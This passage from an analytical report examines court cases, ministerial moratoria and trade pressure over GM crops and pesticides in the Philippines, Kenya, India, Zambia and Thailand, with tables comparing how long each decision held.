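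These arguments have limits. The doubling is a projection, and nobody can check it while the rice is off the market. The foreign approvals concerned food safety, so they don't resolve the court's worry about how the plant might affect Philippine fields. In its appeal, PhilRice cited the economist Howarth Bouis, who pointed out that half of preschool children in the poorest fifth of the population are stunted, but stunting has many causes and golden rice addresses only one deficiency.

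Masipag says the rice contains little beta-carotene, that the amount varies, and that ordinary vegetables and fruit are a more dependable source. Other opponents cited an Indian study that found the beta-carotene breaks down quickly, so farmers would have to vacuum-pack the unmilled rice. SEARICE (2024), a regional farming group that joined the lawsuit, argued that neither the vitamin nor the pest resistance was worth the potential harm.

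If the petitioners are right about beta-carotene, golden rice is a waste of money, but that doesn't make it dangerous, and the precautionary principle applies only to dangers. The availability of vegetables is also a weak argument against golden rice, because the children who lack vitamin A are mostly those whose families don't eat enough vegetables. The petitioners' best point, which the court accepted, is that nobody was properly monitoring what happened after approval.

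A court applying a rule about environmental damage will also tend to give more weight to the risk of contamination than to the harm from delaying a useful crop. Contamination would be visible and might be permanent. Delay leaves some children short of a vitamin every year, but no one can identify which children were harmed by it.

### How foreign was the technology?

Philippine public institutions held both permits. UPLB owns and licenses the Bt aubergine, and PhilRice, the state rice institute, held the permit for golden rice. But the key inventions came from abroad. Two scientists working in Switzerland and Germany created golden rice in 1999, the agrochemical company Syngenta patented it, and PhilRice developed it locally with the International Rice Research Institute. Both crops are imported technologies by origin, but by 2024 neither depended on a foreign company for continued supply.

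Meanwhile, farmers went on planting GM maize, which the Philippines first approved for growing in 2002. It covered 741,000 hectares by February 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). A campaign that warned of corporate control over seeds had stopped two crops from public breeders but not the established commercial one. The most likely reason is that the lawsuits challenged new permits, and by 2012 GM maize was already established on hundreds of thousands of hectares.

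PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Court of Appeals' rulings and to let it resume work in the meantime. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case on 1 December 2025, with the halt still in force, and does not appear to have ruled since. Government projects to support the two crops have also stopped. Several provinces, including Bohol and Negros Occidental, have their own bans on growing GM crops.

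### Kenya's ban outlives the decision to end it

Kenya already had a biosafety law and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, when the cabinet used public health law to ban GM crops and food in November 2012. The ban was in effect a moratorium, meant to last until scientists had reviewed the health effects. A task force reported in 2014, but the government has never published the findings.

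On 3 October 2022, during a drought, President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban and authorised the growing and import of GM white maize. Paul Mwangi, a lawyer, sued ten days later, followed by a farmers' organisation called the Kenya Peasants League and others. On 15 December 2022 the High Court suspended the cabinet's decision until it had heard expert evidence, explicitly adopting the precautionary principle. The attorney general asked the Court of Appeal to lift the suspension, but three judges refused, according to an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project.

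The Law Society of Kenya had meanwhile brought its own case in a different court, which handles land and the environment. It wanted to combine its case with the others, but a High Court judge refused in June 2023 because the cases sought different remedies and neither court had the power to hear both.

Kenya's Environment and Land Court ruled against the Law Society in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023). It held that the cabinet had no duty to consult the public before changing a policy, and noted that nobody had consulted the public about imposing the ban either. The Law Society also complained that officials had withheld information, but the court rejected this because the Law Society had never asked for the information in writing. The court also said that nobody had asked it to decide whether GM maize was safe.

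The Kenyan court took the precautionary principle as seriously as the Philippine one did. It said that the principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. But it decided that Kenya's laws already did this, because they required risk assessments and public notices and gave the regulator power to refuse approval. The two courts differed over how far to trust the regulator.

The Law Society lost the case, but the ruling still helped it by creating another control point. The judge ruled that anyone growing or selling GM maize needed a licence from the environment authority as well as the biosafety regulator's approval.

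The first Kenyan lawsuit to finish lost, partly on technical grounds, and that loss nearly ended the others. The government used it against the remaining petitions, and in November 2024 a High Court judge struck them out as *res judicata*, meaning that another court had already decided the matter. The suspension ended automatically after almost two years, though no court had heard the expert evidence it was meant to allow time for. An early loss can therefore hurt the other cases, even when campaigners file separate lawsuits in the hope that at least one succeeds.

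The Peasants League appealed. On 7 March 2025, in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), Kenya's Court of Appeal restored a halt while it considered whether the petitions should have a full hearing. The appeal judges thought the earlier rulings clearly deserved to be argued over, because one judge had refused to combine the cases on the grounds that they were too different, while another had dismissed one set on the grounds that they were the same.

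The judges in Nairobi also thought that waiting would make an eventual win useless. The government had not disputed that GM crops are very hard to remove once farmers have them, since they reproduce and cross with other varieties. The judges wrote that controlling seed distribution "would be impossible at scale", and saw this as a reason to stop the seed before it arrived. The same difficulty had allowed smuggled seed to defeat bans in India and Brazil.

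### What Kenya allows in 2026

The March 2025 ruling blocked GM imports. The judges ordered officials to take no further action to permit them or to carry out the cabinet's 2022 decision. They did not undo anything officials had already done, or rule on safety or on whether the cabinet had acted lawfully, so the news reports that call the ruling a verdict on GM imports are wrong. The judges expected to need "a couple of months" and told the parties to prepare for a hearing in 2025. Twenty-one months later, the appeal still seems to be undecided.

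*FAIRS Country Report Annual* (Gitonga, 2026), a guide for American exporters, confirms that Kenya still enforces its ban on GM imports and requires a certificate that bulk grain is not GM. In July 2026 the biosafety authority told customs officers that importers must get its clearance for GM products, according to allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026). This seems to conflict with the ban, but the biosafety law has been in force throughout and covers things the court order does not, such as veterinary vaccines.

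| Activity | Position in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growing GM cotton | Legal | The government approved it separately |
| Growing GM maize | Halted | Court orders; it would also need an environmental licence |
| Importing GM food or feed | Halted | Court of Appeal's order of March 2025 |
| Importing GM veterinary vaccines | Possible with clearance | The court order covers only crops and food |

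A second set of lawsuits could keep GM maize out even if the league loses its appeal. A judge in the western city of Kisumu has issued an interim order against approvals of GM maize. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Temporarily Stops Govt From Handling, Transferring, or Using GMO Maize* says the order binds the biosafety authority, but the text it quotes names the plant health inspectorate. The court has since heard final arguments, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*.

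In November 2025 the High Court in Machakos gave seed campaigners a more final win. It struck down rules against farmers sharing uncertified seed and removed the criminal penalties for trading it, according to Leny (2026), in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*. Campaigners see the two rulings as parts of one movement for farmers' control over seed, but the second may undermine the first. Indian dealers used an exemption for trade between farmers to sell illegal GM cotton seed, and Kenyan inspectors have now lost an easy reason to seize unlabelled seed.

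### A drought tests the court order

In June and July 2026, western Kenya had some of its lowest rainfall in decades. In *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) cut their forecast for the maize harvest from 4.5 million tonnes to 2.2 million. They expect Kenya to need to import a record 2.3 million tonnes, four times as much as the year before. Maize prices had passed 50,000 shillings (about $388) a tonne by late August.

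Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries export in quantity. South Africa has 2.5 million tonnes of maize to export, but much of it is GM. Tanzania and Uganda, which usually sell Kenya non-GM white maize, have little to spare this year. Zambia has a surplus of about 1.47 million tonnes after a bumper harvest, which would be enough to close the gap, but it may restrict exports in case its next harvest is poor. The three countries are forecast to export only 1.6 million tonnes in total. Even if Kenya bought all of it, it would still be about 700,000 tonnes short.

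So the court order probably does harm this year, mainly by making food more expensive. Lifting the GM ban would mainly let in South African grain, because maize from the United States, Brazil and Argentina is mostly yellow and would still face a 50% tariff. In *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, Sihlobo (2026) argues for lifting the ban. Sihlobo has an interest in the outcome as South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and chief economist of its agribusiness chamber, but the arithmetic is much the same in the American figures.

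Livestock farmers also pay more for feed. The chairman of Kenya's feed manufacturers says that more than 90% of the maize and soya on world markets is GM and cheaper than non-GM crops, according to ScienceAfrica's *Kenya's GMO Resistance Threatens Future of Livestock Farming*. Opponents of GM crops answer that Kenya's harvests are low because of poor soil and too little fertiliser, and that GM seed would make farmers dependent on foreign companies. These are reasonable arguments about what Kenyans should plant, but they are less relevant to what Kenyans should import after a failed harvest.

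The 2022 drought led Kenya's cabinet to lift the ban on GM crops. In 2026 the cabinet still supports the crops but can't act on that until the judges decide. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, and maize prices are already an issue.

### India: a minister, a pesticide and a split court

India stopped the same Bt aubergine without a court ruling. Its regulator approved Mahyco's crop in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held seven public hearings around the country, and on 9 February 2010 he announced a moratorium until independent studies had satisfied both scientists and the public. His reasons were that scientists disagreed about the evidence, state governments were opposed, and there was no urgent need for the crop. *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024), an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project, instead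 attributes the moratorium to serious health concerns that emerged in field trials.

Ramesh could say this openly because a minister is allowed to weigh public opinion, whereas a judge would have had to find a legal fault in the approval. The moratorium has lasted almost 17 years, through several changes of minister and one change of ruling party, partly because lifting it requires the public to be satisfied, which no laboratory can establish. Bangladesh, meanwhile, has let its farmers grow Bt aubergine since 2014.

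Indian courts can ban a product when its apparent victims are visible, as the Supreme Court did with endosulfan, an insecticide that Sri Lanka had banned in the 1990s. A plantation company owned by the state of Kerala sprayed it from the air over cashew trees in Kasaragod district for more than 20 years, until 2000. People in nearby villages reported unusual numbers of birth defects and neurological illnesses. Scientists still dispute how many of these cases endosulfan caused, but by 2011 photographs of disabled children had made the district known across India. On 13 May that year, in a case brought by a left-wing youth organisation, the court banned the making, sale and use of endosulfan for eight weeks while experts investigated.

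The judges extended the ban, and India's official list of prohibited pesticides still cites that order. Two weeks before it, governments had agreed to phase out endosulfan worldwide under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Farmers also had other insecticides. The court was therefore pushing in a direction that the rest of the world had already taken, even though India was then the largest producer. (That also makes endosulfan an imported technology only by origin, since a German company had invented it.)

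Compensation was harder to enforce than the ban. Officials could check whether factories had stopped producing, but paying the victims required a state government to find money and people. In 2017 the court ordered Kerala to pay each victim 500,000 rupees within three months. Five years later it found that the state had paid eight of the 3,704 victims.

Opponents of GM mustard in India had no victims to point to and no treaty to invoke. This crop also came from a public institution, Delhi University. The regulator cleared it for release in October 2022, and within weeks the Supreme Court told the government not to go further. On 23 July 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed on whether the approval was valid. Justice B.V. Nagarathna held that it was invalid because the regulator had not properly examined the effects on health and the environment. Justice Sanjay Karol thought the process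 lawful and would have let field trials continue under strict conditions. Both agreed that courts can review such approvals and told the government to write a national policy on GM crops after consulting the public. Because they were split, the case went to the chief justice to assign a larger bench.

### Seminars for judges

Supporters of GM crops have started trying to influence the courts, as campaigners once did. On 30 September and 1 October 2026, members of the Philippine Supreme Court, the Court of Appeals and the academy that trains judges attended a seminar on crop biotechnology at a Manila hotel, followed by a visit to a seed plant. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, describes the programme in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). It organised the event with CropLife Philippines, which represents seed and pesticide companies. A similar workshop in September 2025, held with the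 seed company Bayer, called for a "risk-based application of the precautionary principle" and fewer delays in court.

Judges who must rule on gene transfer have good reason to learn about it, and the speakers included qualified scientists and regulators. But the golden rice appeal was before the Supreme Court during the 2025 workshop, and apparently still was in 2026. ISAAA had been a party to the aubergine case, which the court decided in 2015 before reversing its decision in 2016. One of the 2026 speakers works at UPLB, whose permit is at stake, and Masipag's lawyers could have cross-examined her if she had spoken in court.

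There is no evidence that the seminars have changed a ruling, but they suggest that the industry sees the courts as the obstacle. The Philippine and Kenyan governments already support GM crops. According to the Government Advertising Agency, the chair of Kenya's biosafety board complains that lawsuits continue to hamper the lifting of the ban.

### Which wins lasted

| Decision | What it did | How long it has held |
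|---|---|---|
| Philippines, December 2015 | Permanent ban on aubergine trials | Under 8 months |
| Kenya, December 2022 | Interim halt to lifting the GM ban | Almost 2 years |
| Philippines, April 2024 | Revoked permits for two crops | Over 2½ years, under appeal |
| Kenya, March 2025 | Second interim halt | 21 months so far |
| India, May 2011 | Interim ban on endosulfan | Over 15 years |
| India, February 2010 | Minister's moratorium on Bt aubergine | Almost 17 years |

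The stated length of a court order is a poor guide to how long it will last. The "permanent" ban in the Philippines was the shortest, and the longest court ban began as an eight-week measure. Endosulfan stayed banned because a treaty and government action replaced the court order, and because farmers could do without the pesticide. Courts have mostly only delayed GM crops, as Brazil's did with soya. Judges can end a dispute more cleanly when the remedy is a single act, as in 2025, when Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete people's data.

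Delay can still help a campaign a great deal. Kenya's government has wanted GM maize since October 2022, and four years later farmers still can't legally plant it. Farmers defending their income from GM crops defeated the bans in Gujarat and Rio Grande do Sul, and no such group exists while nobody grows the crop. This favours suing early, as does the courts' preference for the status quo. All the interim orders on GM crops preserved a situation in which the crop was absent. If farmers had already been growing it, that preference would have helped the other side.

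The government mostly determines how a court-ordered delay ends. In the Philippines, the Court of Appeals said officials needed a stronger risk assessment and someone actively monitoring the fields. Officials could have met both requirements and reapplied, but they appealed instead. If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling, they will have to meet the requirements anyway, and could then apply for the same two permits.

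## Depending on donors: Zambia's refusal of GM food aid

Judges have kept GM maize out of Kenya during this year's drought. In 2002, Zambia's government kept it out during a food crisis without a court order. The United States had sent maize as aid for people who had lost their harvest. Zambia needed donors to feed its people, but President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize because some of it was GM. No famine followed, and Zambia still bans unprocessed GM grain.

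### From acceptance to refusal

Zambia harvested 738,000 tonnes of cereals in 2002, a third less than its recent average, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2003), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office. Seed and fertiliser had reached farmers late, so the crops were at a crucial stage when the rains stopped. About 2.9 million Zambians, 26% of the population, needed an estimated 224,000 tonnes of food aid, according to figures compiled in Zerbe's *Feeding the famine* (2004). Five other countries in southern Africa were also short of food.

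The United States supplied 68% of the food aid that reached the region over the next year, nearly 500,000 tonnes worth about $275 million. It mostly sent American crops instead of cash. American grain handlers mix GM and ordinary maize, so any shipment might contain both. People can plant whole kernels instead of eating them, but milled maize can't grow.

The GAO says that American officials and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, told Zambia in February and March 2002 that the maize would probably include GM varieties. According to an account on the campaign site GMWatch, the government learned this only once the grain was in the country. Either way, the vice-president said in June that Zambia would gladly take the American maize that Zimbabwe had refused.

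Public debate over the next two months changed the government's mind. On 12 August ministers held an open meeting, where almost everyone opposed GM maize except aid officials, a South African expert and two university deans. Killeen (2002), who attended and opposed the maize, had expected to be in the minority. The US State Department later complained that the audience had shouted down scientists who favoured the maize. Four days after the meeting, the government suspended all GM imports and distribution.

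USAID, the American aid agency, then invited seven Zambian scientists to examine the evidence. They visited the United States, South Africa and several European countries, and recommended refusal. They reported that GM maize could erode local varieties, that its safety was not settled, and that planting it might endanger exports of baby corn, honey and organic food to Europe. On 29 October the agriculture minister confirmed the refusal on precautionary grounds, according to SADOCC's *Zambia* (2002).

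Other scientists were divided over the quality of the Zambian report. The GAO asked seven biotechnology experts to review it. On health, two thought it fair and accurate, two did not, and three gave no answer. On the environment, three thought it fair and accurate and two did not. According to Sithole, a team of scientists from the regional body SADC reached the opposite conclusion to Zambia's.

### What Zambians ate instead

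The government ordered donors to remove 19,000 tonnes of maize already in the country and turned away another 57,000. The combined 76,000 tonnes would have fed 1.5 million people for three months. Some people who needed food disagreed with the decision. Local people broke into the stores and took some of the maize, according to ENN's *Uganda learns from Zambian GM food controversy*.

Zambia had several sources of food to replace the GM aid. The United States sent 30,000 tonnes of sorghum and bulgur wheat. The WFP had donated 80,000 tonnes of non-GM food by January 2003, according to a news report that GMWatch reposted as *GM-free food aid to Zambia* (2003). Zambia also planned large commercial imports, and Forced Migration Review mentions 300,000 tonnes from South Africa.

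Over the whole year, aid and commercial imports more than covered the national cereal shortage, which was smaller than people had thought because Zambia's census had overstated the population by a million. But the countryside still had a serious problem, because traders sold most of the imported maize in towns. When assessors surveyed 48 villages, fewer than 10% reported that maize was readily available.

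Between August and December 2002, 78% of surveyed Zambian households cut the number of meals they ate, and 58% went without food for a whole day. About a third sold more livestock than usual, which would have left them poorer after the crisis ended. These figures don't show how much of the hunger the refusal caused, because deliveries were late across the region.

The WFP's own evaluation found that famine did not occur at any point in the operation (WFP (2003)). Surveys in selected districts of Zambia and three neighbours that winter generally found acute malnutrition in 2–8% of young children, below the 10–15% that would indicate a severe food crisis. The best-documented hunger deaths were in Malawi, where estimates range from 500 to 1,200, and they came mostly in the first half of 2002, before the GM dispute. Zambia has no comparable count. The surveys could have missed local pockets of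 starvation, and Zambia lacked the technical capacity for regular nutrition monitoring, so we can't conclude that the refusal killed nobody.

### The neighbours that milled the grain

Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe compromised by taking the maize but having it milled so that nobody could plant it. The table compares all six countries. The last column shows the share of its intended recipients that the WFP was reaching by November 2002.

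| Country | People in need | Decision on GM maize | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 3.5 million | Accepted; milling required once planting began | Nearly 100% |
| Swaziland | 250,000 | Accepted without objection | 75% |
| Zambia | 2.9 million | Refused, even milled | 45% |
| Mozambique | 650,000 | Accepted if milled | 40% |
| Lesotho | 650,000 | Asked for milling, loosely enforced | 35% |
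| Zimbabwe | 6.7 million | Accepted if milled, under strict handling rules | 30% |

The two countries with the fewest restrictions did best, and USAID officials thought having few restrictions was part of the reason. But Zambia, which refused all GM food aid, did slightly better than three countries that accepted it. Mozambique had bad roads and too few aid organisations in the worst-hit districts, and Zimbabwe restricted the number of charities that could work there. Zambia's refusal must have slowed deliveries, but obstacles like those in Mozambique and Zimbabwe could slow them just as much.

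Milling had drawbacks too. At one point more than 80,000 tonnes of maize for Zimbabwe sat in foreign ports waiting for permits. Milled maize keeps for three months instead of twelve, and milling it in South Africa could add as much as $80 a tonne to the cost. At that rate, milling all the maize that Zambia refused would have cost about $6 million. One unexpected benefit was that the mills could add vitamins and minerals, which the WFP did for about 70,000 tonnes.

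The United States would not agree to send only milled grain. American officials said that milling the grain in the United States would delay the aid and double its cost. They also worried that agreeing would encourage the idea that unprocessed maize was unsafe. The dispute eased for the other countries when South Africa agreed to mill the grain.

### Did Europe talk Zambia into it?

Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, argues in his 2008 book *Starved for Science* that Europe deserves much of the blame for keeping GM crops out of Africa. Sacks, in a review of the same title, says Paarlberg blames both African and European governments for the limited use of biotechnology on a hungry continent. In his view, Europeans can do without GM food because they have plenty to eat. Africans have more to gain from better crops, but European aid, campaigners and food buyers have passed Europe's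 preferences on to them.

Some of the evidence from Zambia supports this. *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that one Zambian scientist said doubts raised by the British Medical Association were the main reason for the refusal. The association had said in 1999 that it was too soon to endorse GM food, and it dropped its objections only in 2004.

But not all European institutions advised Zambia to refuse. On 28 August 2002, twelve days after the suspension, the European Commission's delegation in Zambia said that EU scientists had found no evidence of harm from the GM maize varieties they had assessed, and suggested importing the maize in a form other than whole grain. The UN's food and health agencies had said much the same five days earlier. American officials thought both statements came too late and were too weak. Zambia's refusal of milled maize still went further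 than either the Commission or the UN had recommended.

Zambians also had an argument that did not come from Europe. They ate maize at every meal, much more of it than Americans did, and many of them were already weak from hunger. Critics said that nobody had tested GM maize under those conditions. This was a reasonable argument for more research, but not evidence that the maize was harmful.

It isn't clear how far the government believed that GM maize was dangerous. Mwanawasa said that hunger was "no justification to give them poison", as quoted in Reason's *Demon Seed*. Yet Forced Migration Review reports that the government was willing to let 130,000 Angolan refugees in Zambia have milled GM maize. Ministers may have cared less about refugees, or they may have been less worried about toxicity than Mwanawasa implied.

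### How much trade was at risk

Zambia exported $119 million of farm products in 2003. Paarlberg (2006), in *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, counted every product that a nervous buyer might associate with GM crops, including honey and the meat of animals that could have eaten GM feed. These exports were worth $5 million. Only 4% of that, about $200,000, went to Europe, and nearly all the rest went to other African countries.

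The true figure may be higher, because Paarlberg's list does not name baby corn, one of the products that worried the Zambian scientists. If customs officers recorded baby corn as a vegetable, the $5 million would not include it. Buyers can also be stricter than the law. The Commission's delegation promised that growing GM maize would not affect Zambia's other farm exports to the EU, but it could not promise that supermarkets would keep buying them. A private importer once rejected Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten GM maize from South Africa.

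British supermarkets seem to have made a threat of this kind. They telephoned Agriflora, a company in Lusaka that grew vegetables for export, and warned that GM food aid would jeopardise its sales of organic baby corn. Agriflora and other exporters then went to the president. This account comes from Paarlberg's book, as summarised in a University of Pittsburgh lecture, so it isn't neutral evidence. But other research describes a similar pattern. In *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries*, Gruère and Sengupta (2009) found 29 cases in 21 countries where buyers' GM-free rules had reportedly affected government decisions. Local traders did the lobbying under pressure from foreign buyers, who rarely approached governments themselves.

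Gruère and Sengupta judge Zambia's fear of losing exports "largely unjustified". That seems right for the country as a whole, but Agriflora could have lost an important customer. A few exporters with a lot to lose can have more influence than a larger number of hungry villagers, who are harder to organise.

But exports can't explain why Zambia went further than its neighbours. By Paarlberg's figures, Zimbabwe sold Europe about $6.8 million of products that buyers might have linked to GM crops, more than 30 times as much as Zambia, yet it accepted milled maize. Milling would also have dealt with most of the export problem, because flour can't be planted. The obvious explanation for refusing milled grain is the stated worry about health, whatever ministers privately thought.

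### Was the aid a way of selling GM crops?

Zerbe blames Washington, arguing that American food aid had little to do with the famine and was mainly meant to spread GM crops in Africa. American maize exports to the EU had fallen from $305 million in 1995 to $2 million in 2001. If African countries started growing GM maize, Europe would be more isolated in its opposition and might have to reopen its market.

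Zerbe argues persuasively that the United States had alternatives. Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize, and a cash donation could have bought some of it. Cash was also faster, because the WFP needed one to three months to deliver food it bought in the region and three to five months to deliver donated crops. But American law and habit favoured sending American grain, which helped American farmers.

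The evidence for a deliberate plan to get GM maize planted is much weaker. The United States had sent the same kind of maize to Zambia for years, and USAID officials said they had not expected any objection. After Zambia refused, they sent sorghum and bulgur. This looks more like an aid system designed around American farmers than a scheme to spread seed. But the worry that milling would make whole maize look unsafe shows that trade interests influenced a decision about relief.

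Political scientist Jennifer Clapp points out in *The Political Economy of Food Aid in an Era of Agricultural Biotechnology* that countries rarely reject food aid, and that donors rarely blame each other as strongly as they did in this dispute. Many researchers in the 1990s had thought that food aid was no longer very political.

Zerbe also suggests that Zambia kept refusing because forecasters expected a maize surplus the next year and farmers feared that American grain arriving late would push prices down. That could explain why the government held firm in early 2003, but not its decisions in August and October 2002, because farmers in the region don't plant maize until about mid-November.

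American pressure probably made refusal more popular. An anonymous State Department official said "Beggars can't be choosers", and Tony Hall, the American ambassador to the UN's food agencies, called the refusal a crime against humanity. Killeen says the August meeting became very anti-American because the United States would not offer Zambians a choice between GM and non-GM food. Mwanawasa could then present refusing the aid as a defence of Zambian sovereignty, and said he would not use his people as "guinea pigs".

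### Donors on both sides

Besides sending grain, the United States supported GM research in Africa through USAID, along with a Program for Biosafety Systems that advised governments on their rules for GM crops. One GM crop project at KARI, Kenya's agricultural research institute, cost $6 million over 14 years before its partners abandoned it, according to a hostile article in Common Dreams (2009). After the Zambian dispute, American agencies surveyed their overseas posts about GM food aid and gave southern African countries technical help with biotechnology, according to a follow-up by the GAO.

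European influence is harder to quantify, because some of it came as conditions on aid. Gruère and Sengupta list an EU requirement that Malawi not use assistance money to buy GM grain. The EU also preferred to buy food aid within the region, which made non-GM maize easier to provide. It confirmed no food for the WFP's regional operation until October 2002, when it pledged about 140,000 tonnes. Zerbe thinks Zambia's refusal attracted extra European aid. The timing is consistent with that, but the pledge covered all six countries, so it doesn't show how much Zambia gained.

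Zambia's other funding did not stop. The World Bank approved a $50 million emergency drought loan for the country in 2002, the same amount it lent Malawi, which had accepted the maize. Zambia also owed nothing for the food it refused, whereas the Philippines still had to repay the export-credit loans for Bataan.

Smaller countries had less freedom. Swaziland and Lesotho depended heavily on an American law that let them export goods to the United States duty-free. Zerbe connects this with Swaziland's silence about GM maize and Lesotho's quick retreat from its request for milling. Because they needed far less food than Zambia, both countries could have found other supplies more easily, but they had no easy substitute for the American market.

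### What became of the ban

Zambia kept the ban after the crisis. In June 2004 a deputy minister said Zambia's position had not changed, according to News24's *Zambia refuses GM foods* (2004). In October 2005, when the country was importing maize again, South African exporters had to have every consignment tested. Border officials would destroy any maize that failed, at the exporter's expense, according to The Times of Zambia's *SA Company Engaged to Inspect Imported Maize* (2005).

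Zambia has since relaxed its rules on processed food. In July 2019 its regulator let some companies import products containing GM ingredients after a scientific committee found them safe to eat, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Zambia increases GMO imports after assessment shows ‘products safe for consumption’* (2019). The U.S. Commerce Department's *Zambia Country Commercial Guide* states that companies may now import GM food products, but that Zambia still prohibits unprocessed GM products and growing GM crops. It isn't clear whether officials made any exceptions during the severe drought of 2024.

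Zambia has therefore ended up close to where Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe were in 2002, allowing GM food that nobody can plant. It officially objected to eating GM food for about 17 years, and has objected to planting it for 24 so far. A campaign might learn from this that a rule against planting is easier to keep than a rule against eating, because the government can still feed people GM food in a bad year.

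### When dependence on donors helps a campaign

Dependence helped Zambia's campaign because the donors disagreed. A government can refuse one donor's goods if another will pay for a substitute, and in 2002 non-GM maize was for sale nearby. The amount refused also has to be small enough to replace. Zimbabwe needed more than twice as much food aid as Zambia and was running out of foreign currency, so the same refusal would have been much more dangerous there.

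Zambia also benefited from its neighbours' acceptance of American maize. Much of the rejected grain went to Malawi, which left more of the region's non-GM supply for Zambia. James Morris, the head of the WFP, said there was "no way" to feed the region without some GM food. If all six countries had refused it, they would have competed for the same limited stocks, and Zambia might have had to accept GM food or let people starve.

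Dependence on a donor hurts a campaign when only that donor can supply what is needed in time, or when the donor is also an essential export market. It can do harm even if the government keeps refusing, because the people who suffer from the refusal may have had no part in the decision. The crowd at the August meeting was not representative of the families in the south who were eating roots.

A campaign can take foreign money and still have local support, since people with real grievances often need outside help to publicise them. Two better signs of local support are whether the campaign ever disagrees with its funders and whether local people will give up time or income for it. Zambia's refusal does well on the first, because the government rejected the milling compromise that both the EU and the UN had suggested. The evidence on the second is mixed. Export growers lobbied for the ban,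 but they did so to protect their sales to foreign supermarkets, and might have changed sides if the supermarkets had.

The clearest test of a campaign's support is whether it lasts after the funding or publicity ends. By 2005, international attention had faded, but Zambia was still making exporters test their maize. This shows lasting support inside the government, though not necessarily among the public. To judge a newer campaign, one could check its accounts to see what share of its income comes from abroad, then ask which members would still attend a hearing if that income stopped.

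## Trade retaliation and trade law: Thailand's pesticides and Mexico's maize

Zambia's refusal of American maize in 2002 cost American farmers little because the maize was a gift. Thailand and Mexico, however, paid for their imports, so exporters stood to lose large sales when Thailand voted to ban the weedkiller glyphosate in 2019 and when Mexico set out to phase out GM maize. The US government took up the exporters' case, and both countries partly gave way. Thailand went ahead with bans on two other pesticides, and Mexico still forbids farmers to plant GM maize.

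### How a ban on weedkiller threatened soya imports

Thai campaigners wanted to get rid of glyphosate, paraquat and chlorpyrifos. They tested fruit and vegetables for residues and publicised the results. Injuries to farmers increased support for the campaign. In 2017 more than 50 farmers in the sugarcane districts of the north-east suffered severe chemical burns and infections, according to an activist quoted in Dialogue Earth's *Heavily reliant on pesticides, Thai agriculture is ‘trapped in a vicious cycle’*. Some had been working in flooded fields contaminated by paraquat runoff, and some lost a leg.

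In April 2017 Thailand's health ministry recommended banning paraquat and chlorpyrifos and restricting glyphosate. The National Hazardous Substances Committee, which has the final say, chose to restrict all three instead. It later reaffirmed that decision despite objections from the ombudsman and the human rights commission, according to The Nation's *Dangerous farm chemicals still allowed for at least two years*.

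After the March 2019 election, Mananya Thaiset, from the same party as the new health minister, became deputy agriculture minister. She said she wanted the ban because she had attended many farmers' funerals as a mayor. On 7 October, a panel she chaired voted 9–0 to ban all three chemicals, with the importers absent. On 22 October, the national committee agreed and set the ban to start on 1 December.

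The ban triggered a separate rule that covered imported food. Thailand puts hazardous substances in four categories, and nobody may make, import, sell or possess anything in category 4. Under a 2017 health ministry rule, food must contain no trace of a category 4 pesticide, whether it comes from Thailand or abroad. Thailand had no glyphosate limits of its own and used those of Codex, the international food standards body run by the FAO and WHO, which allows 20 parts per million in soya. Moving glyphosate to category 4 would probably have cut that limit to zero. A lobbyist for Bayer, the German company that sells glyphosate as Roundup, explained this to American officials in an email released with Yu's *ASEAN Trip Book for AJG* (2019).

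The United States sold Thailand $593 million of soybeans and $180 million of wheat in 2018, according to Reuters' *Thailand’s chemical ban would hurt crop exporters* (2019). Thailand had even more to lose, because it imports over 98% of its soya, mostly from Brazil, where farmers also spray glyphosate over GM soya as it grows. A zero limit on residues would have cut off most of the protein in Thai animal feed.

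### Bayer, Washington and the prime minister

Bayer asked the US Department of Agriculture for help on 18 September 2019. Its lobbyist, Jim Travis, wanted American officials to press the Thai government for a science-based review, as they were already doing in Vietnam. He learned about the soya problem only after the panel's vote. Once he passed on this information, the dispute concerned American farmers as well as a German chemical company.

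On 17 October Ted McKinney, the department's under secretary for trade, wrote to Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha. His letter, which USDA (2019) later released, mentioned only glyphosate. McKinney wrote that a ban would "severely impact" imports of soybeans and wheat, and that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base such rules on sound science. He asked Prayut to delay a decision until American experts could present their evidence, and to keep the existing residue limits.

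The committee voted for the ban five days later. Thai newspapers then published the letter, and campaigners pointed to McKinney's earlier links with chemical companies. The following spring, an American trade official was "a bit leery" of sending another letter because of what had happened to this one, according to *USSEC Comments* (Prado and Anderson, 2020).

The lobbying continued less publicly. *In the weeds* (Tanakasempipat, 2020) describes more than 200 pages of documents that an American environmental group obtained. In one email, a trade official asked Bayer what motivated Mananya, since knowing might help with counter-arguments. Travis replied that she had no record as a committed environmentalist. Two days after the vote, he advised that "all efforts should be focused on the PM". American officials also shared a paper on how Sri Lanka's glyphosate ban had affected its farms.

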